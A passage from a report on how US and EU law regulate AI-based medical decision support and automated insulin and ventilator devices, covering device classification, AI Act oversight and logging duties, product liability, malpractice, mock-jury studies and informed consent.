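The FDA doesn't specify how soon a decision must be made to count as urgent. The new leniency can apply to software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke, but not to software that predicts one within 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger write that it is unclear how the FDA would treat software that falls between these two cases. A recommendation to raise a ventilator's oxygen fraction now would almost certainly count as urgent, while a plan for next week's arm exercises would not.

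For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends explaining the software's inputs, method, data and test results in plain language. The software should also show what is missing or unusual in the current patient's data. For example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases, is a device because the doctor can't see enough about its inputs or which of them influenced the advice.

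The new guidance also warns against information overload and accepts a more general description of the algorithm. This seems sensible, since doctors in the eye-tracking study paid little extra attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe. But that finding also weakens the case for relying on the fourth criterion, because a clinician can have all the information needed to review the advice and still miss an error.

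### Updating the algorithm

When both versions count as devices, US regulations place them in class II, the middle of three risk classes. One entry covers software that recommends changes to insulin therapy, and another covers software that calculates doses and commands a connected pump. The version that requires a nurse's approval therefore still needs FDA review, though the two versions need different evidence. The developer of the automatic version would have to address sensor faults, limits and fallback modes, which the FDA's 2023 closed-loop guidance covers.

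A significant change to either version would normally require another review. Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The developer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

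For the insulin algorithm, a plan might allow retraining once a year on new patient records. It could require the developer to test each new version on 500 patients whose data was not used in training, and to release it only if it recommends dangerously high doses no more often than the old one. Otherwise, the old version would stay in use. The figure of 500 is invented, but the developer would have to set its own sample size and pass mark before seeing the results.

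Such a plan probably could not turn the advisory version into the automatic one. The FDA expects planned changes to keep the device within its intended use, and its regulations describe recommending insulin changes and commanding a pump as different uses. Even if a hospital had an excellent approval record, the developer would still need to apply again before the software could act alone.

### Device classes in Europe

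The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices by risk into classes I (lowest), IIa, IIb and III (highest). A manufacturer can usually certify class I software itself. A notified body, an independent organization designated by a national authority, must assess products in the higher classes.

Rule 11 covers the advisory version. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, explains that software providing information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is class IIa by default. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An insulin overdose can be fatal, so the advisory version could be class III even if a nurse approves every dose.

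Rule 22 places the automatic version in class III. It covers therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device treats the patient, and it lists closed-loop systems as an example. The rule has no exception for low-risk treatments, so the manufacturer of a therapy robot that adjusts its own assistance would also need to consider it.

European rules therefore separate the two versions more sharply than US rules do, but the difference depends on how a notified body judges the worst harm that bad advice could cause. If the body decides that a nurse could follow a recommendation that would kill the patient, both versions fall in the same class.

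These rules may soon change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025) would amend the MDR, including Rule 11. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the stated aim is to match software classes more closely to clinical risk. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from 5 June, shows that member states were still considering the proposal.

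Lawyers disagree about how much the new Rule 11 would change. Gleiss Lutz expects software to start in class I, which would be a fundamental shift, since almost none is there today. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and expects almost all medical software to stay in class IIa or above. Software for "serious" or "critical" situations would still go into a higher class, but Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) considers these words too open to interpretation, which helps explain the disagreement. An insulin program would probably remain in a higher class under either reading, while a program that suggests therapy games is more likely to move down.

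### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of requirements for "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. Both insulin versions would be high-risk. Some class I software would not be, so moving a therapy-game program down to class I could exempt it from both the Act's high-risk requirements and notified-body assessment.

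The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The main reason is that technical standards and national systems for assessing products aren't ready.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only adds convenience or automation doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger someone. Under this definition, a screen that displays a patient's exercise scores might fall outside the high-risk category, but software that controls an insulin pump would not, because a wrong dose can injure the patient.

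Manufacturers had wanted medical devices removed from the direct requirements of the EU's AI Act. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that the European Parliament supported putting the AI requirements into the device rules, but the Council preferred to keep both sets of rules and prevailed. As a compromise, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act requirements it will limit because device law already gives equal protection. It may limit Articles 12 (logs) and 14 (human oversight), but not Article 26 (users' duties).

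A developer that has sold at least one unit of a particular model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Removing a clinician's approval would probably be such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

*Artificial intelligence*, a statement from the notified-body association Team-NB, warns that the extra year may not be enough because countries have done little to designate bodies for AI assessments. The Omnibus lets existing notified bodies assess high-risk AI under certain conditions, but only for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the requirements apply to medical devices.

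The pending device reform could change the requirements again. Technology Industries of Finland's *Extensive Proposal to Amend Medical Device Regulations* describes a plan to move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the Commission could add requirements later.

The Omnibus has already moved machinery in this way. The Commission has to write rules for machinery that reflect the AI Act's requirements on logs and human oversight, but the articles it has to carry over don't include those on users' duties. If medical devices followed the same route, manufacturers might still have to build in oversight while hospitals lost their duty under the AI Act to provide it.

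### Logs, oversight and the stop control

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people identify risks and monitor the system's performance. For medical devices, the article doesn't list the fields to record, so a log could satisfy it without showing whether a nurse accepted a dose, rejected it or was unsure. The Act does require logs to identify who verified a result in one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance.

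Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. Oversight has to be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. As far as appropriate, the person overseeing it must be able to do the following:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
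- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe state

An automatic pump can probably meet the Act's oversight requirement without anyone approving each dose. The Act requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, but it has no similar rule for medical treatment. It also requires oversight to match a system's level of autonomy, which makes sense only if some systems can act by themselves.

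A stop button alone would not be enough, because a nurse watching a pump with a faulty Libre 3 sensor might have seen no reason to press it. Effective oversight would also need an independent glucose check and someone who knew how to act on the result. The pump would have to keep giving background insulin after being stopped for this to count as a safe state.

Some actions on the list aren't always possible, such as reversing an insulin dose or supervising a pump while asleep. The words "appropriate and proportionate" give manufacturers some room, but don't specify how far a dose limit or alarm can replace a person's supervision. The Commission has to publish guidelines on applying these requirements, which could clarify this.

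The critics Gaube and Wilson, with their colleagues, ask whether intervention would work in practice, which is a stricter standard than a list of controls. A manufacturer could meet that standard more easily for a ventilator with a nurse beside it than for the same ventilator in a patient's bedroom.

Article 26 requires the organization using the system, such as a hospital, to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organization controls the logs, it must keep them for at least six months. These duties address some of the failures in earlier trials. A nurse uneasy about an insulin rate needs the authority to stop it, and a ward that receives advice all night needs enough staff to read it.

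The Act does not impose these duties on people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a patient who runs an insulin pump at home has no duty to arrange oversight. A clinic might have one if it uses the system to manage the patient's treatment, but this is less clear than it would be on a ward.

### Whether the rules reward nominal approval

If regulators treated habitual approval as a safeguard, developers would have a reason to include an "accept" button even if no one used it carefully.

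The American exemption carries some of this risk because it depends on whether the developer intends clinicians to be able to review the advice, and the statute doesn't require anyone to measure how often clinicians catch mistakes. Exempt software also falls outside the FDA's system for reporting device malfunctions, which produced many of the insulin pump records described earlier. Gonzalez and Newberger support lighter rules for some low-risk software but question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They are especially concerned about risk scores and likely diagnoses that developers haven't properly validated.

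Adding an "accept" button wouldn't qualify most ventilation and insulin-dosing devices for the exemption, because their software analyses continuous signals or supports urgent decisions. The risk of nominal approval is greater for software that gives slower advice based on test results and medical records. The FDA says developers of such software may need usability tests to find out whether it meets the fourth criterion. A developer could include wrong recommendations in those tests, as Festor and colleagues did on their simulated ward, and measure how many the clinicians reject.

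In Europe, a clinician's approval of the advice doesn't lower a product's class under Rule 11. A developer might still add a confirmation step to an automatic pump and argue that Rule 22 no longer applies. A notified body could reasonably ask how often clinicians change the recommended dose. If they accept nearly all recommendations, as in the iNCDSS trial, the software largely determines the treatment even though clinicians must confirm it.

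*EU MDR Targeted Revision Classification Rule 11*, a position paper from the medical technology trade association COCIR, includes a version of the rule that would explicitly place software in a lower class if it is used under "healthcare professional oversight". Software for situations with a risk of death or serious deterioration would be in class IIb without that oversight and class IIa with it.

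There is a case for placing software in a lower risk class when a clinician approves its output, since doctors on a simulated ward stopped most unsafe doses. But software could get the same lower class even if its reviewers have no time to check its output. A notified body would assess the product in either class, but the assessment would be lighter in the lower one. Regulators could require evidence that reviewers catch plausible errors under normal working conditions before allowing the lower class.

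## Who answers when treatment causes harm

A device that satisfies regulators can still injure a patient, who may then seek compensation in two main ways. In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that a clinician or hospital fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the same circumstances, and that this caused the injury. In a product liability claim, the patient has to show that the device was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but often doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

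### One overdose, four explanations

Suppose a hospital patient's glucose is 18 millimoles per litre and the target is 6. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 3, so the right dose is 4 units. The patient gets 12 and suffers lasting brain damage. This overdose could happen in several ways.

| Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | An advisory system recommends 12 units, and the physician approves them |
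| Correct advice refused | The system recommends 4 units, and the physician orders 12 |
| Unsuitable limits | A nurse leaves the previous patient's settings on an automatic pump, including a maximum dose of 15 units, and the pump gives 12 |
| Device error | The settings are right, but a software fault makes the pump ignore earlier doses, and it gives 4 units three times |

If the physician accepted wrong advice, the patient has to show that a competent physician would have refused it. That is fairly easy if the chart lists earlier doses of about 4 units and the program recommended a very different dose. It is harder if the program and the physician both relied on the same false glucose reading. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, although many American physicians are not employees of the hospital where they work. The hospital may also be negligent itself, such as by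 giving one physician more recommendations than anyone could check. The most useful log entries would be the readings the program used, what its screen showed, and how long the physician looked at it.

The patient could also sue the program's manufacturer, but a design defect is difficult to prove. In most US states, the patient would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. This test is hard to apply to AI, according to Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), a medical journal article quoted by JD Supra. Patients can suggest better training data or testing, but may struggle to prove their case. Mello and Guha also studied court cases about software errors and found only weak indications of how judges will treat AI. Two years later, HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability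 frameworks* still found no clear framework for claims against AI developers.

If the physician refused correct advice, the manufacturer has a simple defence, and the claim is mainly against the physician and the hospital. Even correct advice from the program doesn't set the standard of care, so the patient needs experts to testify that no competent physician would have given 12 units. They might well do so, but a physician who gave 5 units instead of 4 would be much safer, because courts generally accept a treatment that a respectable minority of the profession would choose. The reason the physician recorded at the time could decide the case. "Starting steroids tonight" would explain a higher dose, since steroids raise glucose, whereas leaving the reason blank would make the refusal look arbitrary.

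If a pump's limits were unsuitable, the mistake may have happened days before the injury, and the nurse on duty may have had no part in it. The patient has to show that a competent nurse would have checked the settings, or that the hospital had no proper procedure for resetting pumps between patients. The manufacturer might share the blame if it could easily have made the pump prompt staff to confirm whether the patient was new. A log of doses would be little help. The patient's lawyer would need to know who entered each limit, when, what the earlier value was, and whether the pump gave a warning.

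If the pump made the error by itself, the clinician and hospital have done nothing wrong, and the patient's claim is against the manufacturer. The log should show the software version, each dose, and how much earlier insulin the algorithm assumed was still working. If that last figure was zero just after a dose of 4 units, the patient has strong evidence of a defect. Even then, the manufacturer may be protected from the claim in the United States.

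### Fewer claims against approved devices

The FDA generally requires the riskiest devices to go through premarket approval, its most demanding route to market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether federal law bars claims that a device approved this way was unsafe. A Medtronic balloon catheter had burst during an operation to widen Charles Riegel's artery, and his widow, Donna, was pursuing the case. The court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one.

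The ruling blocks several kinds of state-law claim, including strict liability and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing or labelling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, it blocks them to the extent that they would impose requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A patient can therefore still argue that the manufacturer broke the FDA's own requirements, for example by building a pump differently from the approved design. That argument fails if the pump matched the approved design, even if the design was bad.

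Most devices reach the American market by the easier 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is similar enough to one already on sale. Crowell & Moring's *US Supreme Court Limits Lawsuits Against Medical Device Manufacturers* explains that these manufacturers don't get the same protection, because the court ruled in 1996 that 510(k) review creates no federal requirements specific to the device.

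A manufacturer's protection from lawsuits over a device's design depends on how the device reached the market, not on whether a clinician approves each dose. Implanted brain stimulators need premarket approval, and some automated insulin systems have also gone through it. Other insulin software is in class II, where manufacturers normally use easier routes. Two patients could suffer the same overdose from the same kind of software fault, and only one might be able to sue over the design.

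Riegel doesn't protect clinicians or hospitals. If a patient can't sue the manufacturer, the patient's lawyer has a strong reason to look for a mistake by the physician who approved the dose or the nurse who set the limits. If neither made a mistake, the patient may get no compensation.

### What mock jurors think of refusing advice

Juries hear many of the American malpractice claims that go to trial, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge clinicians who use AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) describes an online experiment. It used a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults, according to the health news site HealthExec. Each participant read one of four scenarios, all of which ended with harm to the patient.

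| The AI recommended | The physician | Was the care standard? | Did the physician follow the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Accepted | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care | Rejected | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Accepted | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard care | Rejected | Yes | No |

Participants considered both questions in the last two columns. Physicians who accepted AI advice to give standard care reduced their risk of liability. But physicians who rejected unusual AI advice and gave standard care got no similar protection, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Lawyers had often assumed following unusual advice would be the greater risk. Tobia and colleagues conclude that liability law is unlikely to discourage the use of AI for personalized treatment and may even encourage it.

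That conclusion may be too optimistic, because jurors don't decide every case by their own sense of what was reasonable. If documents or experts clearly establish that a physician met the standard of care, the physician is not liable, even if a jury would have preferred the AI's choice. The standard also changes slowly, so older methods could remain acceptable long after AI advice becomes common. Still, lawyers advise clients and settle cases partly by guessing what a jury would do. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a commentary on the experiment, notes that expectations about juries can affect whether physicians follow AI advice, whether hospitals adopt AI systems and whether developers build them.

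Newer experiments are about radiology, which has more FDA-cleared AI products than any other specialty, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes a mock-jury study in which a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI system had detected the bleed than if it had missed it too. When both the radiologist and the AI system had missed the bleed, half sided with the patient. That fell to a third when the researchers also told participants how often the system's negative results were wrong.

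In a follow-up study's scenario, an AI system flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had interpreted the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than if the radiologist had read it only once. A physician who records a dose before seeing the recommendation might similarly be held liable less often. But the results may not apply to dosing, because experts can disagree about the right dose, while a bleed is either on the scan or not.

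These findings could also make audit logs a less reliable record of physicians' judgment. A physician who expects a lawyer to read out every refusal in court may accept doubtful advice, or avoid marking it "unsure". Fear of lawsuits would then raise the agreement rate. A hospital could reduce this pressure by treating refusals made for a sensible reason as good practice, but it can't promise that a jury will agree.

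### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Products that reach the market earlier stay under the 1985 law.

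Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on a pump, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription. The advisory and automatic versions of an insulin program are therefore both products. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so people with diabetes who run their own automated insulin systems on software written by volunteers may have nobody to claim from if the software makes an error.

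A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Expectations are especially high for life-sustaining medical devices. A court can find such a device defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, which could help a patient who threw away a leaking insulin pod. The court must also consider how other products, such as another company's glucose sensor, could affect the device.

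Warnings alone don't make an unsafe product safe. Foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse, such as a user's lapse in concentration. That could help the patient whose nurse left the old settings on the pump, since a manufacturer can expect busy staff to do this occasionally.

### Updates, learning and changes by hospitals

Under the European Union's 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The EU has removed this defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. If a manufacturer's update makes a pump miscalculate glucose trends, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the pump worked when it was sold. The patient's compensation may be reduced if they negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the injury.

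A manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and this behaviour causes harm. If continuous learning substantially changes an AI system, the changed system legally counts as newly on the market from that moment, and the usual ten-year deadline for claims starts again. The manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence.

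Hospitals could also face product liability. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that connects an advisory insulin program to a pump, so that doses no longer need approval, might fall under this rule because it has changed the product's purpose and increased the risk. It would then be liable for defects related to the change even if its engineers had been careful.

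### Evidence, presumptions and missing logs

A patient rarely has the records needed to prove a software fault. Under the European Union's directive, patients who show that their claim is plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the defendant to present it in an understandable form, so a manufacturer might have to supply a readable history of doses and settings instead of raw data files. Courts must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary.

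The court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence it should disclose, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When a case is too complex for the patient to prove, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. A patient suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works to qualify for this lower standard of proof. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

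A device that lacks a legally required log also counts as breaking safety rules. But the AI Act's log requirement doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028, so before then a patient would have to rely on another law that requires a log. Even after that date, the required log might not show whether the nurse accepted the dose. That gap would not give the patient a presumption of a defect, and the nurse might have no record of what happened.

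The directive also limits how far a clinician's approval protects the manufacturer. If a defective program recommends 12 units and a careless physician approves them, the physician's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the physician or hospital afterwards. At home, the patient may be the one who approves the dose, and a court can reduce compensation if the patient was at fault. A confirmation button could therefore protect the manufacturer more at home than in hospital, although a patient who confirms a dose that looks reasonable has hardly been negligent.

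### National laws before the deadline

Each member state must write the directive into its own law. About two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Another 12 states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its new law on 27 October. German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and software companies, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A patient suing a pump manufacturer might then obtain data from the company that made the sensor.

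The national laws are supposed to be nearly identical, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found notable differences among the drafts. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden, for example, have dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulties a patient must face before a court eases the burden of proof. Patients in countries that miss the deadline could be worse off, because they generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it.

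National law still governs negligence by clinicians and hospitals. Patients whose physician rejected the device's correct advice will gain little from the new directive, because the product wasn't defective.

### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that people who supervise automated systems often take the blame for failures they could barely influence. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them with little practice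 for such an emergency.

A physician who approves insulin doses could be in a similar position. The log shows the physician's name beside the 12 units, but perhaps not the 60 other recommendations that arrived that morning. *Riegel* can make this worse by leaving the physician as the only person the patient can sue. A contract can also make it worse if the hospital agrees to cover the developer's losses. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, advise health care organizations to negotiate their licences carefully for this reason and to match their monitoring to each tool's liability risk.

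A good reply to Elish is that without a named clinician, an injured patient might face a manufacturer that blames the hospital's settings and a hospital that blames the software. A clinician knows the patient, can explain what happened, and has professional duties that a company's support staff don't. A clinician who expects to answer for a dose may also check it more carefully.

The reply makes a strong case for giving every patient a clinician who must explain the treatment, but not for making that clinician pay for a hidden software fault. Who pays should depend more on who could have prevented the injury. If the hospital gave the physician two seconds to review each recommendation, the hospital had more control than the physician. Removing clinicians entirely wouldn't settle who should pay, because someone still chooses the device's limits, buys it and decides how many staff will watch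 it.

A hospital can also cause harm by avoiding the technology. Stanford HAI, which published Mello and Guha's policy brief, notes that older decision-support software has prevented injuries and malpractice claims, so courts or patients might eventually consider it harmful not to adopt such tools.

### Explaining, reporting and correcting

The patient shouldn't have to wait for a court ruling to learn what happened. Even if nobody yet knows who is liable, the hospital can tell the patient within days that they got 12 units instead of 4 and show them the log. It can also keep the pump and its data unchanged, since a restart or update could erase evidence.

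Reporting doesn't depend on blame either. American hospitals have to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer when a device may have caused a death, and the manufacturer when it may have caused a serious injury. These reports shouldn't wait for the patient's lawsuit, which could take years, because a fault in one pump may be present in thousands of others. The correction also depends on what caused the overdose. The manufacturer has to repair a software fault, but the hospital has to fix a careless handover between patients and should check every other pump on the ward for old settings.

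Fear of liability can delay corrections if people think that making one amounts to admitting the product was defective. The European Union's directive partly addresses that fear. Under the directive, a recall doesn't by itself create a presumption that the product was defective, although a court can take it into account, and a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

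### What patients should know before they consent

Clinicians normally need a patient's informed consent, which means explaining the important risks and the alternatives. An advisory system on a ward is arguably just another source the physician consults, but this argument is weaker if the physician accepts almost all of its recommendations, because the patient may believe that a person is choosing the dose. With an automatic device, the patient needs to know what it changes without a clinician's approval, what it does when a sensor fails, and how soon a professional will notice a problem, which for a pump at home may not be until the next appointment.

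In the United States, a patient who sues over informed consent generally has to show that the clinician left out an important risk, that this risk caused the injury, and that knowing about it would have changed the decision. Many users of automated insulin delivery would find the last point hard to prove, because a reasonable patient might well have accepted a small risk of software faults if the pump improves glucose control as much as the trials suggest.

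Signing a consent form also doesn't mean a patient accepts every risk of treatment. A patient who accepts that insulin can cause low glucose has not agreed to receive another patient's settings. Under the new European directive, a contract cannot remove or limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured patient, so a waiver in a pump's terms of use would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

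A patient who arrives unconscious can't agree to automatic ventilation, and staff can't delay treatment to discuss algorithms. Staff can tell the family which settings the ventilator adjusts by itself, and tell the patient later. Someone choosing an insulin pump has more time to ask questions, such as whether the pump had premarket approval. A clinician may not think to mention this, but approval could limit the patient's right to sue if the pump's design turns out to be dangerous.
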